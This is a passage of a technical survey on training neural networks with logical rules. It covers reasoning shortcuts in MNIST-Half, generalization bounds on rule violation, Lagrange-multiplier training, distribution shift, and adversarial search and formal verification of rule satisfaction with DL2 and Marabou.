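Even rough estimates of uncertainty can help developers decide which concepts to label. In a task with patterns of coloured shapes, DeepProbLog started with labels for ten red squares. When people labelled the objects that BEARS rated most uncertain, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 more labels. It levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by DeepProbLog's own confidence. Accuracy on the task's final labels was high throughout, so it could not have guided the choice.

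### Can independent outputs express doubt?

BEARS averages whole networks because a single network with independent outputs has difficulty representing this kind of doubt. Take a training pair showing a 2 and a 3. The three mappings label it (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1), and if there is no reason to prefer one mapping, each pair should get a probability of 1/3. Independent outputs can give 1/3 to each of the names 2, 3 and 4 for the first image, and to 3, 2 and 1 for the second. But this creates nine equally likely pairs, and only three of them add up to 5. The semantic loss is then −log(1/3), or 1.10, whereas committing to any one mapping gives a loss of 0, so training pushes the network toward false confidence. The average of several networks can represent the doubt correctly because it keeps the two names in each pair together.

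*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem with the example of a traffic light that never shows red and green together. If a network outputs probabilities r for red and g for green, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg. The loss is zero only if r or g is exactly zero, so the network cannot fully satisfy the rule and still represent uncertainty about which light is on.

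Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute that independence is to blame. They represented each light with an MNIST image, a 1 for on and a 0 for off, and trained a separate network for each light. The only supervision was whether the pair obeyed the rule. When the training data included pairs that broke the rule, both networks learned to read their digits almost perfectly. When it contained only pairs that obeyed the rule, the networks reported both lights as off for every input. They conclude that the bias towards fixed answers in the earlier paper arose because its training data left out pairs that broke the rule.

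The experiment shows that negative examples matter, but it does not test whether independent outputs can represent uncertainty. Eight deterministic mappings fit the positive examples alone, including "always off" for both lights, but only the intended mapping fits once negative examples are added. That leaves no uncertainty to represent, so a network that cannot represent it is at no disadvantage. MNIST-Half is a better test because three mappings still fit even though every pair has its correct sum.

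Much of the training that uses soft penalties also lacks negative examples. A penalty on unlabelled inputs usually treats the rule as true of every input, as in the positive-only case. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that such a penalty is used alongside an ordinary task loss, as in semi-supervised learning. The task loss helps to the extent that it identifies the concepts, which it fails to do in MNIST-Half.

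They also argue that independence does not limit what a full system can express. A language such as DeepProbLog can build dependent concepts from independent random choices, much as one hidden coin toss can decide the state of both lights. Marra and colleagues agree that independence is a modelling choice, and point to systems that represent dependence between concepts directly. But they add that the results on uncertainty and shortcuts apply wherever a developer imposes independence on the network's outputs, as the standard semantic loss does.

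### Checking the rules before training

Since deterministic shortcuts depend on the rules and the data, developers can look for them before training. The 2024 benchmark suite rsbench combines shortcut-prone tasks with a procedure for counting the shortcuts. The procedure lists every possible combination of true concepts. According to Takemura and colleagues, that means 3,125 combinations for MNIST-Half but about 387 million for a task with 18 concepts of three values each.

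Takemura and colleagues instead use a logic solver to search for mappings that satisfy the rules but differ from the intended one. They ran it on eight rsbench tasks and stopped each search at 10,000 mappings. The last column counts only shortcuts that use every name exactly once.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
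| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The counts for the two smallest addition tasks match the calculations above. For the last three tasks, the researchers used only two to eight invented examples in place of the training data, and they simplified the Kandinsky task. The full data might rule out many of these mappings.

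Each search took about half a second or less, but the problem is hard in general. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. They also show that checking only for pairs of concepts that can be swapped can miss shortcuts. Suppose that three outputs must be named 0, 1 and 2, and that each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Moving every name one step forward still satisfies these rules, even though swapping any two names breaks one.

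When the solver finds a shortcut, the paper's repair method fixes the meaning of one output on which the shortcut and the intended mapping differ, then searches again. MNIST-Half needed one output fixed. BDD-OIA needed 21 and Kandinsky needed 8, which is every output in both cases. For those two tasks, the repair specifies the meaning of every concept, which is the expensive supervision that the rules were supposed to replace. The paper reports that a second driving task was still not repaired after 100 rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because fixing all 21 of that task's outputs would leave only the intended mapping.

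### A table of failures that are not all shortcuts

Training may not find an optimum with the right concepts even when one exists. Takemura and Inoue added equations to MNIST-Half and measured digit accuracy on the MNIST test images of 0 to 4, averaged over ten runs. Their comparison includes two versions of NeurASP, one with a program that lists digit pairs explicitly and one with its original arithmetic rule.

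| Method | Four equations | Adding 0+2 | Adding 0+2, 0+3 | Adding 0+2, 0+4 | Adding all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 21.1% | 26.2% | 35.4% | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
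| NeurASP, listed pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, arithmetic | 41.0% | 41.1% | 91.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

For several methods, the number of test images of each digit suggests that the low scores are not evidence of shortcuts, although the paper presents them that way. The MNIST test set has 980 zeros, 1,135 ones, 1,032 twos, 1,010 threes and 982 fours. Both shortcuts read 0 and 1 correctly and misread the other digits, so each would score 2,115 out of 5,139, or 41.2%. The NeurASP and MatLP results in the first column are close to this score.

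The 19.1% digit accuracy for semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks is what a network would score by always answering "0" or always answering "4". Always answering "0" satisfies only one of the four equations, and always answering "4" satisfies none. Such a network has failed to fit the training data, so it has not found a shortcut. Takemura and Inoue write that these methods kept high constraint satisfaction, but a constant answer would contradict that claim, and the table reports only digit accuracy.

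The scores for DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog, which are as low as 0.2%, are stranger. Random guessing would do far better, and so would any mapping that fits the equations, because every such mapping reads 0 and 1 correctly. One possible cause is a mismatch between the network's outputs and the names of the digits. In the BEARS experiments, DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all fitted the same four equations and read about 43% of digits correctly, although Logic Tensor Networks needed an extra entropy term because its training was unstable. The 2026 scores for these methods therefore reflect the training set-up more than resistance to shortcuts.

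Probably none of the ten MatLP runs found the intended mapping, since even one success would have raised the average from 41.1% to about 47%. Shortcut A may be easier to learn, because early in training a network that cannot yet distinguish a 2 from a 4 can account for the sum 6 by labeling both "3". However, the example program printed for MatLP accepts only a 2 and a 3 as the explanation for 5, which would exclude both shortcuts. If the experiment used that program unchanged, the 41.1% would also reflect a failure to fit.

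The equation 0 + 2 = 2 already eliminates all of the wrong mappings, yet with it MatLP reached only 68.3%, and NeurASP with the arithmetic rule stayed at 41.1%. Takemura and Inoue expected each new equation to eliminate more wrong mappings, but the later equations must have helped in some other way. Once a network reads 0 correctly, the sum in 0 + 3 = 3 is in effect a label for the 3, so these examples teach the digits almost directly.

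## What a low violation rate in training guarantees on new inputs

A network can reach a low violation rate by making antecedents false or by learning the wrong concepts, so the rate is poor evidence of what the network has learned. It can still help predict how often the network will break the rule on new inputs. In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) worked out how reliable that prediction is, how much a penalty can reduce accuracy, and when enforcing the rule at prediction time helps.

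In their setting, a classifier gives each input a probability for every label, and the rule divides the labels for that input into allowed and forbidden ones. Two averages over all inputs describe the classifier:

- The risk R is the average probability that it gives to wrong labels.
- The violation V is the average probability that it gives to forbidden labels.

Training minimizes R + ρV, where ρ is the penalty weight (λ in the first section). For the digit network, a "label" is a pair of answers, one for the upright image and one for the turned copy.

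Developers usually train with cross-entropy and semantic loss instead of R and V. Since 1 − p is never larger than −log p, an average semantic loss of 0.05 still guarantees an average violation of at most 0.05.

### New inputs of the same kind

Suppose that the penalty used m unlabelled inputs and that new inputs come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V on new inputs ≤ V in training + complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

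The complexity term measures how well the available networks can fit random noise on m inputs. The bound needs this term because the network was trained to have low violation on those same inputs, and a flexible network may have memorized them. For a simple linear classifier with ten labels and limited weights, the term is at most √(10/m). With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the two extra terms add up to 0.044, so a training violation of 0.01 guarantees a violation of at most 0.054 on new inputs. With 100 inputs, they add up to 0.44. For large neural networks, standard estimates of complexity are often so high that the bound is uninformative.

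Developers can avoid the complexity term by measuring V on inputs kept out of training. With 10,000 such inputs, they can be 95% confident that the true violation is at most 0.012 above the measured one, however large the network is.

This guarantee covers only the weakest sense of generalization, that the rule holds on new inputs of the same kind. It applies equally to a network that satisfies the rule vacuously, so it does not show that the rule holds for the intended reason. The analysis by Wang and colleagues includes a baseline that learns nothing from the data but has practically zero violation, because it spreads its probability evenly over the allowed labels.

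Beyond the penalized rules themselves, the guarantee covers only what those rules entail about the same outputs. If one rule entails another, the entailed rule's violation rate can't be higher than the first rule's. If a rule follows from two others together, its violation rate is at most the sum of theirs. These bounds don't apply to a language model's answers to questions the penalty never covered.

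### What the penalty weight buys and costs

Call the network with the lowest risk the task optimum, and the network with the lowest R + ρV the penalized optimum. Let V_min be the lowest violation that any available network achieves. Wang and colleagues prove that

V of the penalized optimum ≤ 1/ρ + V_min

The proof compares the penalized optimum with a network whose violation is V_min. That network's total loss is at most 1 + ρV_min, because no risk exceeds 1. The penalized optimum has the lowest total loss, so its penalty ρV is also at most 1 + ρV_min. Dividing by ρ shows that its violation is at most V_min + 1/ρ. If ρ = 10 and some network never breaks the rule, the penalized optimum has a violation of at most 0.1. If ρ is 1 or less, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information.

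The price is a possible rise in risk:

R of the penalized optimum ≤ R of the task optimum + ρ × (V of the task optimum − V_min)

If the task optimum has a violation of 0.03 and V_min is 0.01, a weight of 10 could raise the risk by up to 0.2. This can happen even if the rule is always correct. Suppose that there is one input with three labels, and that only two networks are available:

| Network | Correct label | Other allowed label | Forbidden label | R | V |
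|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Network A is more accurate, but network B has the lower total loss whenever ρ is above 1/3. B lowers its penalty by moving probability from the forbidden label to another wrong label.

The two bounds are never informative together. The penalized optimum cannot have a higher violation than the task optimum, so the 1/ρ bound adds something only if 1/ρ is smaller than the gap between the task optimum's violation and V_min. The bound on the extra risk, ρ times the gap, is then above 1 and rules nothing out. With a gap of 0.02, for example, this happens when ρ is above 50.

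The same argument gives a more useful result if the rule and the task are compatible. Suppose some network achieves V_min with a risk c above the lowest possible. Then the penalized optimum's risk is also at most c above the lowest possible, and its violation exceeds V_min by at most c/ρ. If c = 0.01 and ρ = 10, these limits are 0.01 and 0.001. In theory, a large weight is therefore fairly safe when the network can satisfy the rule and do the task well at once, but gradient descent may not find the optimum.

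### Few labels and many unlabelled inputs

The penalty can be worth its drawbacks when labels are scarce. Many networks then fit the labelled examples, and some of them are wrong on nearly all other inputs. The penalty needs only unlabelled inputs to exclude networks that often break the rule, which leaves fewer candidates to choose between using the labels.

Wang and colleagues express this as a bound on the trained network's risk. If unlabelled inputs are plentiful, the bound's complexity term for the labelled examples counts only networks with a violation below about 1/ρ + V_min. As the number of labels grows, this term shrinks towards zero with or without the penalty, so the penalty helps less, but the possible rise in risk from using it remains. The smaller benefit fits the experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which semantic loss helped greatly with 100 labels and made almost no difference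 with all the labels.

The benefit also depends on how much the rule excludes. By Wang and colleagues' formula for a linear classifier with ten labels, a rule that forbids one particular label on every input lowers the complexity bound by at most about 2.6%. A rule that few networks satisfy should help more, which is consistent with the larger gains on sudoku in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*.

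### When the rule is sometimes wrong

The noise rate of a rule is the share of inputs whose correct label the rule forbids. If the noise rate is 5%, a perfect classifier has a violation of 0.05. On each input where the rule forbids the correct label, the correct answer adds a penalty of ρ, while an allowed but wrong answer adds 1 to the risk. A network flexible enough to treat each input separately will therefore get all of these inputs wrong once ρ is above 1, so its violation falls to zero and its risk rises to 0.05. The risk is always at least the noise rate minus the violation, so a violation below the noise rate is evidence of mistakes.

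A soft version of constrained inference can also allow for noise. It divides the probability of every forbidden label by a chosen factor, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that some factor above 1 lowers the average cross-entropy if and only if the network's violation is higher than the noise rate, meaning that the network breaks the rule more often than the correct labels do. With a violation of 0.2 and a noise rate of 0.05, a factor of 4 lowers the cross-entropy by at least 0.08. With a violation of 0.03 and the same noise rate, every factor above 1 raises it.

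If the rule is never wrong, strict enforcement is best. It divides the correct label's probability by the total probability of the allowed labels, which lowers the cross-entropy by the semantic loss. A developer who also enforces the rule during training therefore minimizes cross-entropy minus semantic loss, whereas a penalty adds semantic loss to the cross-entropy.

Suppose one network gives probability 0.5 to the correct label, 0.1 to another allowed label and 0.4 to a forbidden one. Enforcing the rule removes the forbidden label and rescales the rest, which raises the correct label's probability to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A second network gives 0.6 to the correct label and 0.4 to the other allowed label, so enforcement changes nothing. The second network has no violation and is better without enforcement, but the first is better with it because most of its error is on the label that the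 rule removes.

A strong penalty can thus leave constrained inference with nothing useful to correct. If the noise rate is 0.05 and V_min is zero, the penalized optimum's violation is at most 0.05 once the penalty weight ρ reaches 20, so constrained inference cannot improve that optimum. But Wang and colleagues show that if constrained inference improves the unpenalized network, training with both methods can also beat that network, as long as ρ is below a limit that depends on the noise.

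### Letting training set the weight

Developers cannot calculate the best ρ from these bounds, because they do not know the violations of the various optima in advance. Instead, they can specify how much violation is acceptable and let training adjust the weight. Each rule then has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which training updates as follows:

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (violation − limit))

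The multiplier rises when the violation is above the limit and falls when the violation is below it. Training alternates between updating the network and the multipliers, a procedure called primal-dual training.

Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, use this method with fuzzy logic and a limit of zero, so their multipliers never fall. They first train without the rules, then update the network more and more times between updates to the multipliers. They prove that this converges to a local solution, which may not be the best overall.

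One task was to assign entities from Wikipedia to about 1,900 types. The rules linked types to those above them in a hierarchy and barred about 555,000 pairs of types, such as "library" and "camera", from applying to the same entity. With 5% of the training data, the method reduced violations from 22,715 to 25 and raised mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, from 68.6% to 80.1%. A fixed penalty did about as well at its best weight, which was the average of the learned multipliers, but finding that weight took an extensive search. The main advantage of the multipliers here was avoiding that search.

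Training on 10% of the labels, with the rest of the data unlabelled, reached 83.8%, slightly better than the 82.8% from using every label. Nandwani and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels explain the difference. The labels broke the hierarchy rules 634,544 times across 294,781 entities, so a correct rule would look noisy when judged against them.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed weights are the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 came within a point. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to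 the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

They also show that sometimes no fixed weight works. Suppose the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. But with a fixed weight ρ, cos x + ρ sin x is lowest at π/2 if ρ is below 1 and at 0 if ρ is above 1. The first breaks the limit, and the second satisfies it but makes cos x as large as possible. Using a multiplier gave the right answer only when they added a method to damp its oscillations.

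Neither kind of weight ensures that the rule will hold on new inputs. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, point out that classical guarantees for a penalized loss cover the total, not the requirement inside it. They prove that a learner which solves the constrained problem can also meet the requirement approximately on new data. It needs about as many examples as ordinary learning does, a number proportional to

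(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the capacity of the available models, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the probability of failure. Halving the tolerated error takes four times as many examples.

For neural networks, the guarantee for multipliers assumes, among other things, that training nearly minimizes the loss for any given multipliers. In an experiment on predicting income, reversing people's recorded gender changed an ordinary network's prediction for about 8% of the test set. With a rule against such changes, predictions changed for less than 1%.

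Even the ideal multiplier may not identify a network that meets the limit. In the cosine example, the ideal multiplier is 1, which makes x = 0 and x = π/2 equally good. At these points sin x is 0 and 1, which average exactly 0.5, but neither point is the solution. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, study this averaging problem and criticize earlier guarantees for leaving an error that no amount of data removes. They prove that this error disappears under certain conditions, but their proof is for kernel methods rather than neural networks, and the number of examples required depends on the unknown data distribution. *AL-CoLe* (2025) instead uses the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty term, and reports that enough samples can bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero.

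An average violation rate can also hide where violations occur. A rate of 1% may mean that the network breaks the rule on every input from a group that makes up 1% of the data. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) therefore give each training input its own multiplier, so that training concentrates on the inputs where the rule is hardest to satisfy. They prove a guarantee that weakens as the largest multiplier grows, and suggest capping the multipliers, which amounts to relaxing the rule on a few inputs.

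In one example, a model must learn a number θ that is as close to 1 as possible but no larger than any input x between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, but training sets θ to the smallest x in its data. With 1,000 evenly spread inputs, that is about 0.001. If inputs near zero are extremely rare, it may be about 0.14 with 1,000 inputs and still about 0.07 with a million. With 1,000 inputs from either distribution, the learned θ breaks the rule on about one new input in a thousand. If small inputs became common, it could break the rule on most of them.

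### When the inputs change

A simple bound covers some cases of distribution shift. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training and q(x) its probability in use, and let v(x) be the network's violation on x. Suppose that no input is more than w times as likely in use as in training, so q(x) ≤ w × p(x). Then

V in use = Σ q(x) v(x) ≤ w × Σ p(x) v(x) = w × V in training

If no input is more than w times as common in use as in training, the violation rate grows at most w-fold. A rate of 0.01 in training becomes at most 0.05 in use if w = 5. If w = 100, the bound is 1, which gives no information. The rate reaches the bound when all the violations are on inputs that become w times as common, as the small inputs in the previous example might.

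*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) uses the same limit on q(x)/p(x), and also a weaker condition that limits only the average of the squared ratio over the training inputs. The weaker condition allows a few inputs to become much more common, but it gives a weaker bound on violations, which is the square root of the product of that average and V. If the average is 5 and V is 0.01, the bound is 0.22.

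If the new inputs were impossible in training, w is infinite and there is no guarantee. If such inputs make up only a share s of the inputs in use, the violation rate is at most wV + s, where w now covers only the remaining inputs. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) similarly uses a separate term for inputs outside the range of the training data. In MNIST-Half, the unseen sums were impossible in training, so s = 1 and even perfect results on the training sums guaranteed nothing about the unseen ones.

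The rule may still generalize without a guarantee. Marra and colleagues cite neurosymbolic systems that did better than purely neural ones when moving from shorter to longer numbers in addition, or from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Presumably these systems benefited from structure shared by the old and new problems, which a comparison of input probabilities doesn't measure.

Other bounds measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. A distance of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the violation. But if the new inputs never occurred in training, the distance is 1 and the bound is again useless. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a bound of this additive form for a different kind of guarantee.

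Optimal transport works even when the training inputs and new inputs do not overlap, because it measures how far the training inputs would have to move to become the new ones. If the average distance is D and the violation changes by at most L per unit of distance, the violation in use is at most the training violation V plus L × D. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) assumes this kind of limit on how fast the loss changes. For image classifiers, L may be very large, because tiny changes to an image can reverse the answer.

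Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use a form of optimal transport to derive a bound that covers changes in both the inputs and the correct answers between training and use. Developers can estimate the bound from samples. It applies to a broad range of losses, presumably including rule violation, but it is not specific to logical rules.

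Training can also prepare a policy for limited shifts in the input distribution. In an example from *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026), the correct decision is 1 for every training input because no training input is above 1. Ordinary training produces a policy that always answers 1, which is wrong for inputs above 1. Requiring the decisions to remain acceptable under nearby distributions produces a policy that switches to 0 before the unsafe region, but it is more cautious on some training inputs.

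Measuring violations needs no labels, so the most direct check is to collect inputs from the new setting and count the violations. If too few of those inputs are available yet, a developer can estimate q(x)/p(x), the ratio of an input's probability density in the new setting to its density in training, and use it to reweight the violations on training inputs. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the error from using an estimated ratio is at most the average absolute error of that estimate.

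A developer can also include the new inputs in training. Chamon and Ribeiro's framework allows the task loss and the rule to use different distributions, so the developer can train on labelled examples from the old setting while applying the rule to unlabelled inputs from the new one. The guarantee on violations then applies to the new setting, but accuracy there remains uncertain, and the rule must still be true.

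## Penalizing violations on searched and generated inputs

A developer who has no inputs from the new setting can still apply the rule to more inputs during training, by searching near each training input for one that breaks the rule and applying the penalty there. Researchers often call this property-driven training, though *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) uses that name for any method that trains a network directly on a specification.

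For images, the searched region usually contains every image z that differs from a training image x by at most ε in each pixel. The number ε is the radius of the region, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Training then has a min-max objective:

minimize the average over training examples of [task loss at x + λ × the largest violation at any z in the region around x]

The inner search changes z while the network stays fixed. The outer step changes the network while z stays fixed.

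### One iteration

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both 0.5, and the network's score for the correct class is twice the first pixel's value minus the second's. The rule requires a score of at least 0.4 for every image within a radius of 0.1. The score at the training image is 0.5, so an ordinary penalty would be zero.

1. The search computes how the score depends on each pixel. Lowering the first pixel and raising the second both reduce it, so a step of size 0.2 leads to (0.3, 0.7).
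2. That point is outside the region. The search moves each pixel back to the nearest allowed value, which gives (0.4, 0.6). The score there is 0.2, a violation of 0.2.
3. Training adjusts the weights, 2 and −1, to raise the score at (0.4, 0.6). With a step size of 0.1, a penalty weight of 1 and no task loss, they become 2.04 and −0.94. The score rises to 0.252 and the violation falls to 0.148.

The next iteration searches again because the worst violation may now occur at a different input. Repeating steps 1 and 2 is projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image classifiers. It finds the exact worst case here because the score is a linear function of the pixels. In a real network, the search can stop at a lesser violation or miss every violation in the region.

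In DL2, Fischer and colleagues search for violations by minimizing the loss of the negated rule. That loss is positive wherever the rule holds, so it gives the search a direction even at a training image that satisfies the rule. But it reaches zero at the first violation, so the search may stop before finding the worst one.

The condition of such a rule, that z lies in the region, depends only on the input. Training therefore cannot satisfy the rule vacuously in the simplest way, which is to make the condition false.

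### DL2's experiments

Fischer and colleagues trained image classifiers with four kinds of region rule:

- Robustness: the correct class keeps a high probability throughout the region.
- Smoothness: the distance between the outputs for two images is less than a fixed multiple of the distance between the images.
- Class similarity: near a photograph of a car, for example, "truck" scores higher than "dog" by some margin.
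- Interpolation: for a blend of two images, the output is close to the same blend of their two outputs.

| Rule and dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with | Rule satisfied without | Rule satisfied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, MNIST | 99.56% | 99.60% | 0.00% | 99.96% |
| Robustness, CIFAR-10 | 92.18% | 92.18% | 0.00% | 99.95% |
| Smoothness, MNIST | 99.62% | 99.56% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
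| Smoothness, Fashion-MNIST | 92.79% | 81.10% | 0.00% | 98.64% |
| Smoothness, CIFAR-10 | 92.11% | 92.05% | 0.00% | 99.55% |
| Class similarity, CIFAR-10 | 91.89% | 88.99% | 50.47% | 99.42% |
| Interpolation, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.60% | 17.58% | 42.19% |
| Interpolation, Fashion-MNIST | 88.58% | 87.77% | 21.24% | 53.16% |

The class similarity rule shows why the region matters. A network trained without the penalty satisfied a version of the rule 93.67% of the time when the researchers checked only the images themselves, but only 50.47% of the time over the surrounding regions. Because of the search, region rules made each pass through the data about ten times slower, while rules on the given images made it about twice as slow.

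The satisfaction figures presumably come from the same kind of search used in training. If so, 99.96% means that for 99.96% of the test images, the search found no violation nearby, though it may have missed some.

DL2 also helped without search. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of the training images labelled and 60% unlabelled, the rule about groups of classes raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4% and rule satisfaction from 74.8% to 90.9%. Another network learned shortest distances in 300 random graphs from rules alone, such as the rule that the distances of neighbouring points differ by at most one step. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the correct distances. Unlike most rules, these determine the answer almost completely.

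### Searching for sentences

Text can't be changed in small continuous steps. In *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, Minervini and Riedel (2018) instead edited sentences to make the model break rules of inference. These included the rules that every sentence entails itself, that contradiction is symmetric, and that entailment is transitive.

The violation is how much the probability of the antecedent exceeds that of the consequent. The search starts with sentences from the training set or a language model. It then changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and keeps edits that increase the violation. A language model filters out implausible sentences. This needs no labels, because contradictions between two answers can be detected without knowing the right answer.

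The researchers tested three networks of the time, DAM, ESIM and cBiLSTM, on SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Among pairs that a network labelled as contradictions, the share it labelled differently when the sentences were swapped ranged from 9.8% (ESIM) to 46.2% (cBiLSTM). The researchers then fine-tuned each network with the penalty for ten passes through the data. Violations fell sharply, but accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set rose by at most 0.3 points.

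For a harder test, they selected the 100 SNLI test pairs on which a given network broke the rules most. They added each pair in reverse order and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. The table gives accuracy before and after training with the penalty.

| Network tested | Pairs selected using DAM | Using ESIM | Using cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.4% → 83.3% | 55.7% → 71.4% | 81.5% → 93.0% |
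| ESIM | 72.4% → 89.1% | 52.1% → 78.1% | 87.0% → 96.5% |
| cBiLSTM | 56.3% → 85.4% | 47.9% → 74.0% | 51.5% → 92.5% |

This is better evidence of learning than a lower violation rate, because the score depends on human labels. The gains also extend to pairs selected using a different network. But the pairs all come from the SNLI test set, and they are apparently the worst cases for the networks before the penalty was added. A new search on the networks trained with the penalty might have found other failures.

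### Conditions on inputs and on outputs

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues extended the method from regions around an image to boxes with separate limits for each input, which suit networks that read physical measurements. They trained a controller to make a small gliding drone follow a straight line. Under one rule, the output must make the drone pitch down if it is far above the line. Under attack, the controller satisfied this rule in 34% of test cases when trained without a penalty and in 98% when trained with DL2.

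For three other rules, satisfaction under attack rose from zero to between 94% and 95% with the best logic for each. The controller's typical error grew from 3% of its output range to between 9% and 18%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers tested only 64 cases.

The problem of vacuous satisfaction recurs when a rule's condition concerns the network's outputs. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with rules such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, dog is at least as probable as frog". They applied the rules throughout a region around each image, and also measured how often the rules held on randomly chosen images in that region.

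| Translation | Accuracy | Satisfied on random nearby images | Satisfied under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.8% | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | 65.5% | 78.2% | 61.7% |
| Gödel R-implication | 58.9% | 65.1% | 86.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Product, "not P, or Q" | 13.1% | 99.9% | 13.3% |

With the last two translations, the network learned to give "cat" a low probability even on photographs of cats. Searching for violations did not prevent this, because the search supplied more inputs on which lowering the antecedent's probability reduced the penalty.

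The Gödel row has a different problem, which is that the attack found violations less often than random sampling did. The network broke the rule on 35% of random images but on only 14% of the images the attack chose.

A network can also be accurate while satisfying a rule only vacuously. On MNIST, the researchers used two if-then rules. One applied when the even digits had a high combined probability, and the other when the odd digits did. With four of the translations, the network gave the same group of digits most of the probability on every image, including images of the other group, so one rule always applied and the other never did. Accuracy stayed near 91% because the correct digit could still have the highest single probability, and satisfaction under attack exceeded 99%.

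### Surviving an attack and passing a proof

The worst violation in the region is at least as large as any that a search finds. A verifier instead tries to prove that the region contains no violation. Marabou, the verifier in the following experiments, either proves the rule, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Verification is NP-hard, so the researchers used very small networks and stopped each attempt after 30 seconds.

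In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks to keep the correct class's score above 3 within a radius of 0.4. They then tried to prove that the networks followed this rule around 500 test images, at that radius and at smaller ones. Their figures for the share proved exclude attempts that ran out of time.

| Training | Satisfied under attack (0.4) | Proved at 0.1 | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | Proved at 0.4 |
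|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79.7% | 49.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.0% | 55.3% | 20.5% |
| Fuzzy logic | 100% | 99.8% | 92.7% | 52.2% | 9.2% |

The penalty helped, but the 100% is misleading because the attack missed many violations. At a radius of 0.4, Marabou reached a verdict on 356 of the 500 images for the DL2 network. It proved the rule for only 73 and found violations the attack had missed for the other 283, or 57% of the 500.

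Even a proof that a network satisfies this rule does not guarantee that its answer will stay the same after a small change to the image. The network can satisfy the rule by giving every class a high score. Flinkow and colleagues think this explains why the network trained without the penalty did so well under attack. A verifier checks the rule as written, so it cannot detect that the rule leaves out part of what the developer wanted.

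The gap was larger for the stricter rule that the correct class must keep the highest score. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained MNIST networks on this rule with a radius of 0.2. They attacked each network using the loss it had trained with, then attacked all of them using the loss from their new logic, QLL.

| Logic | Accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
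|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
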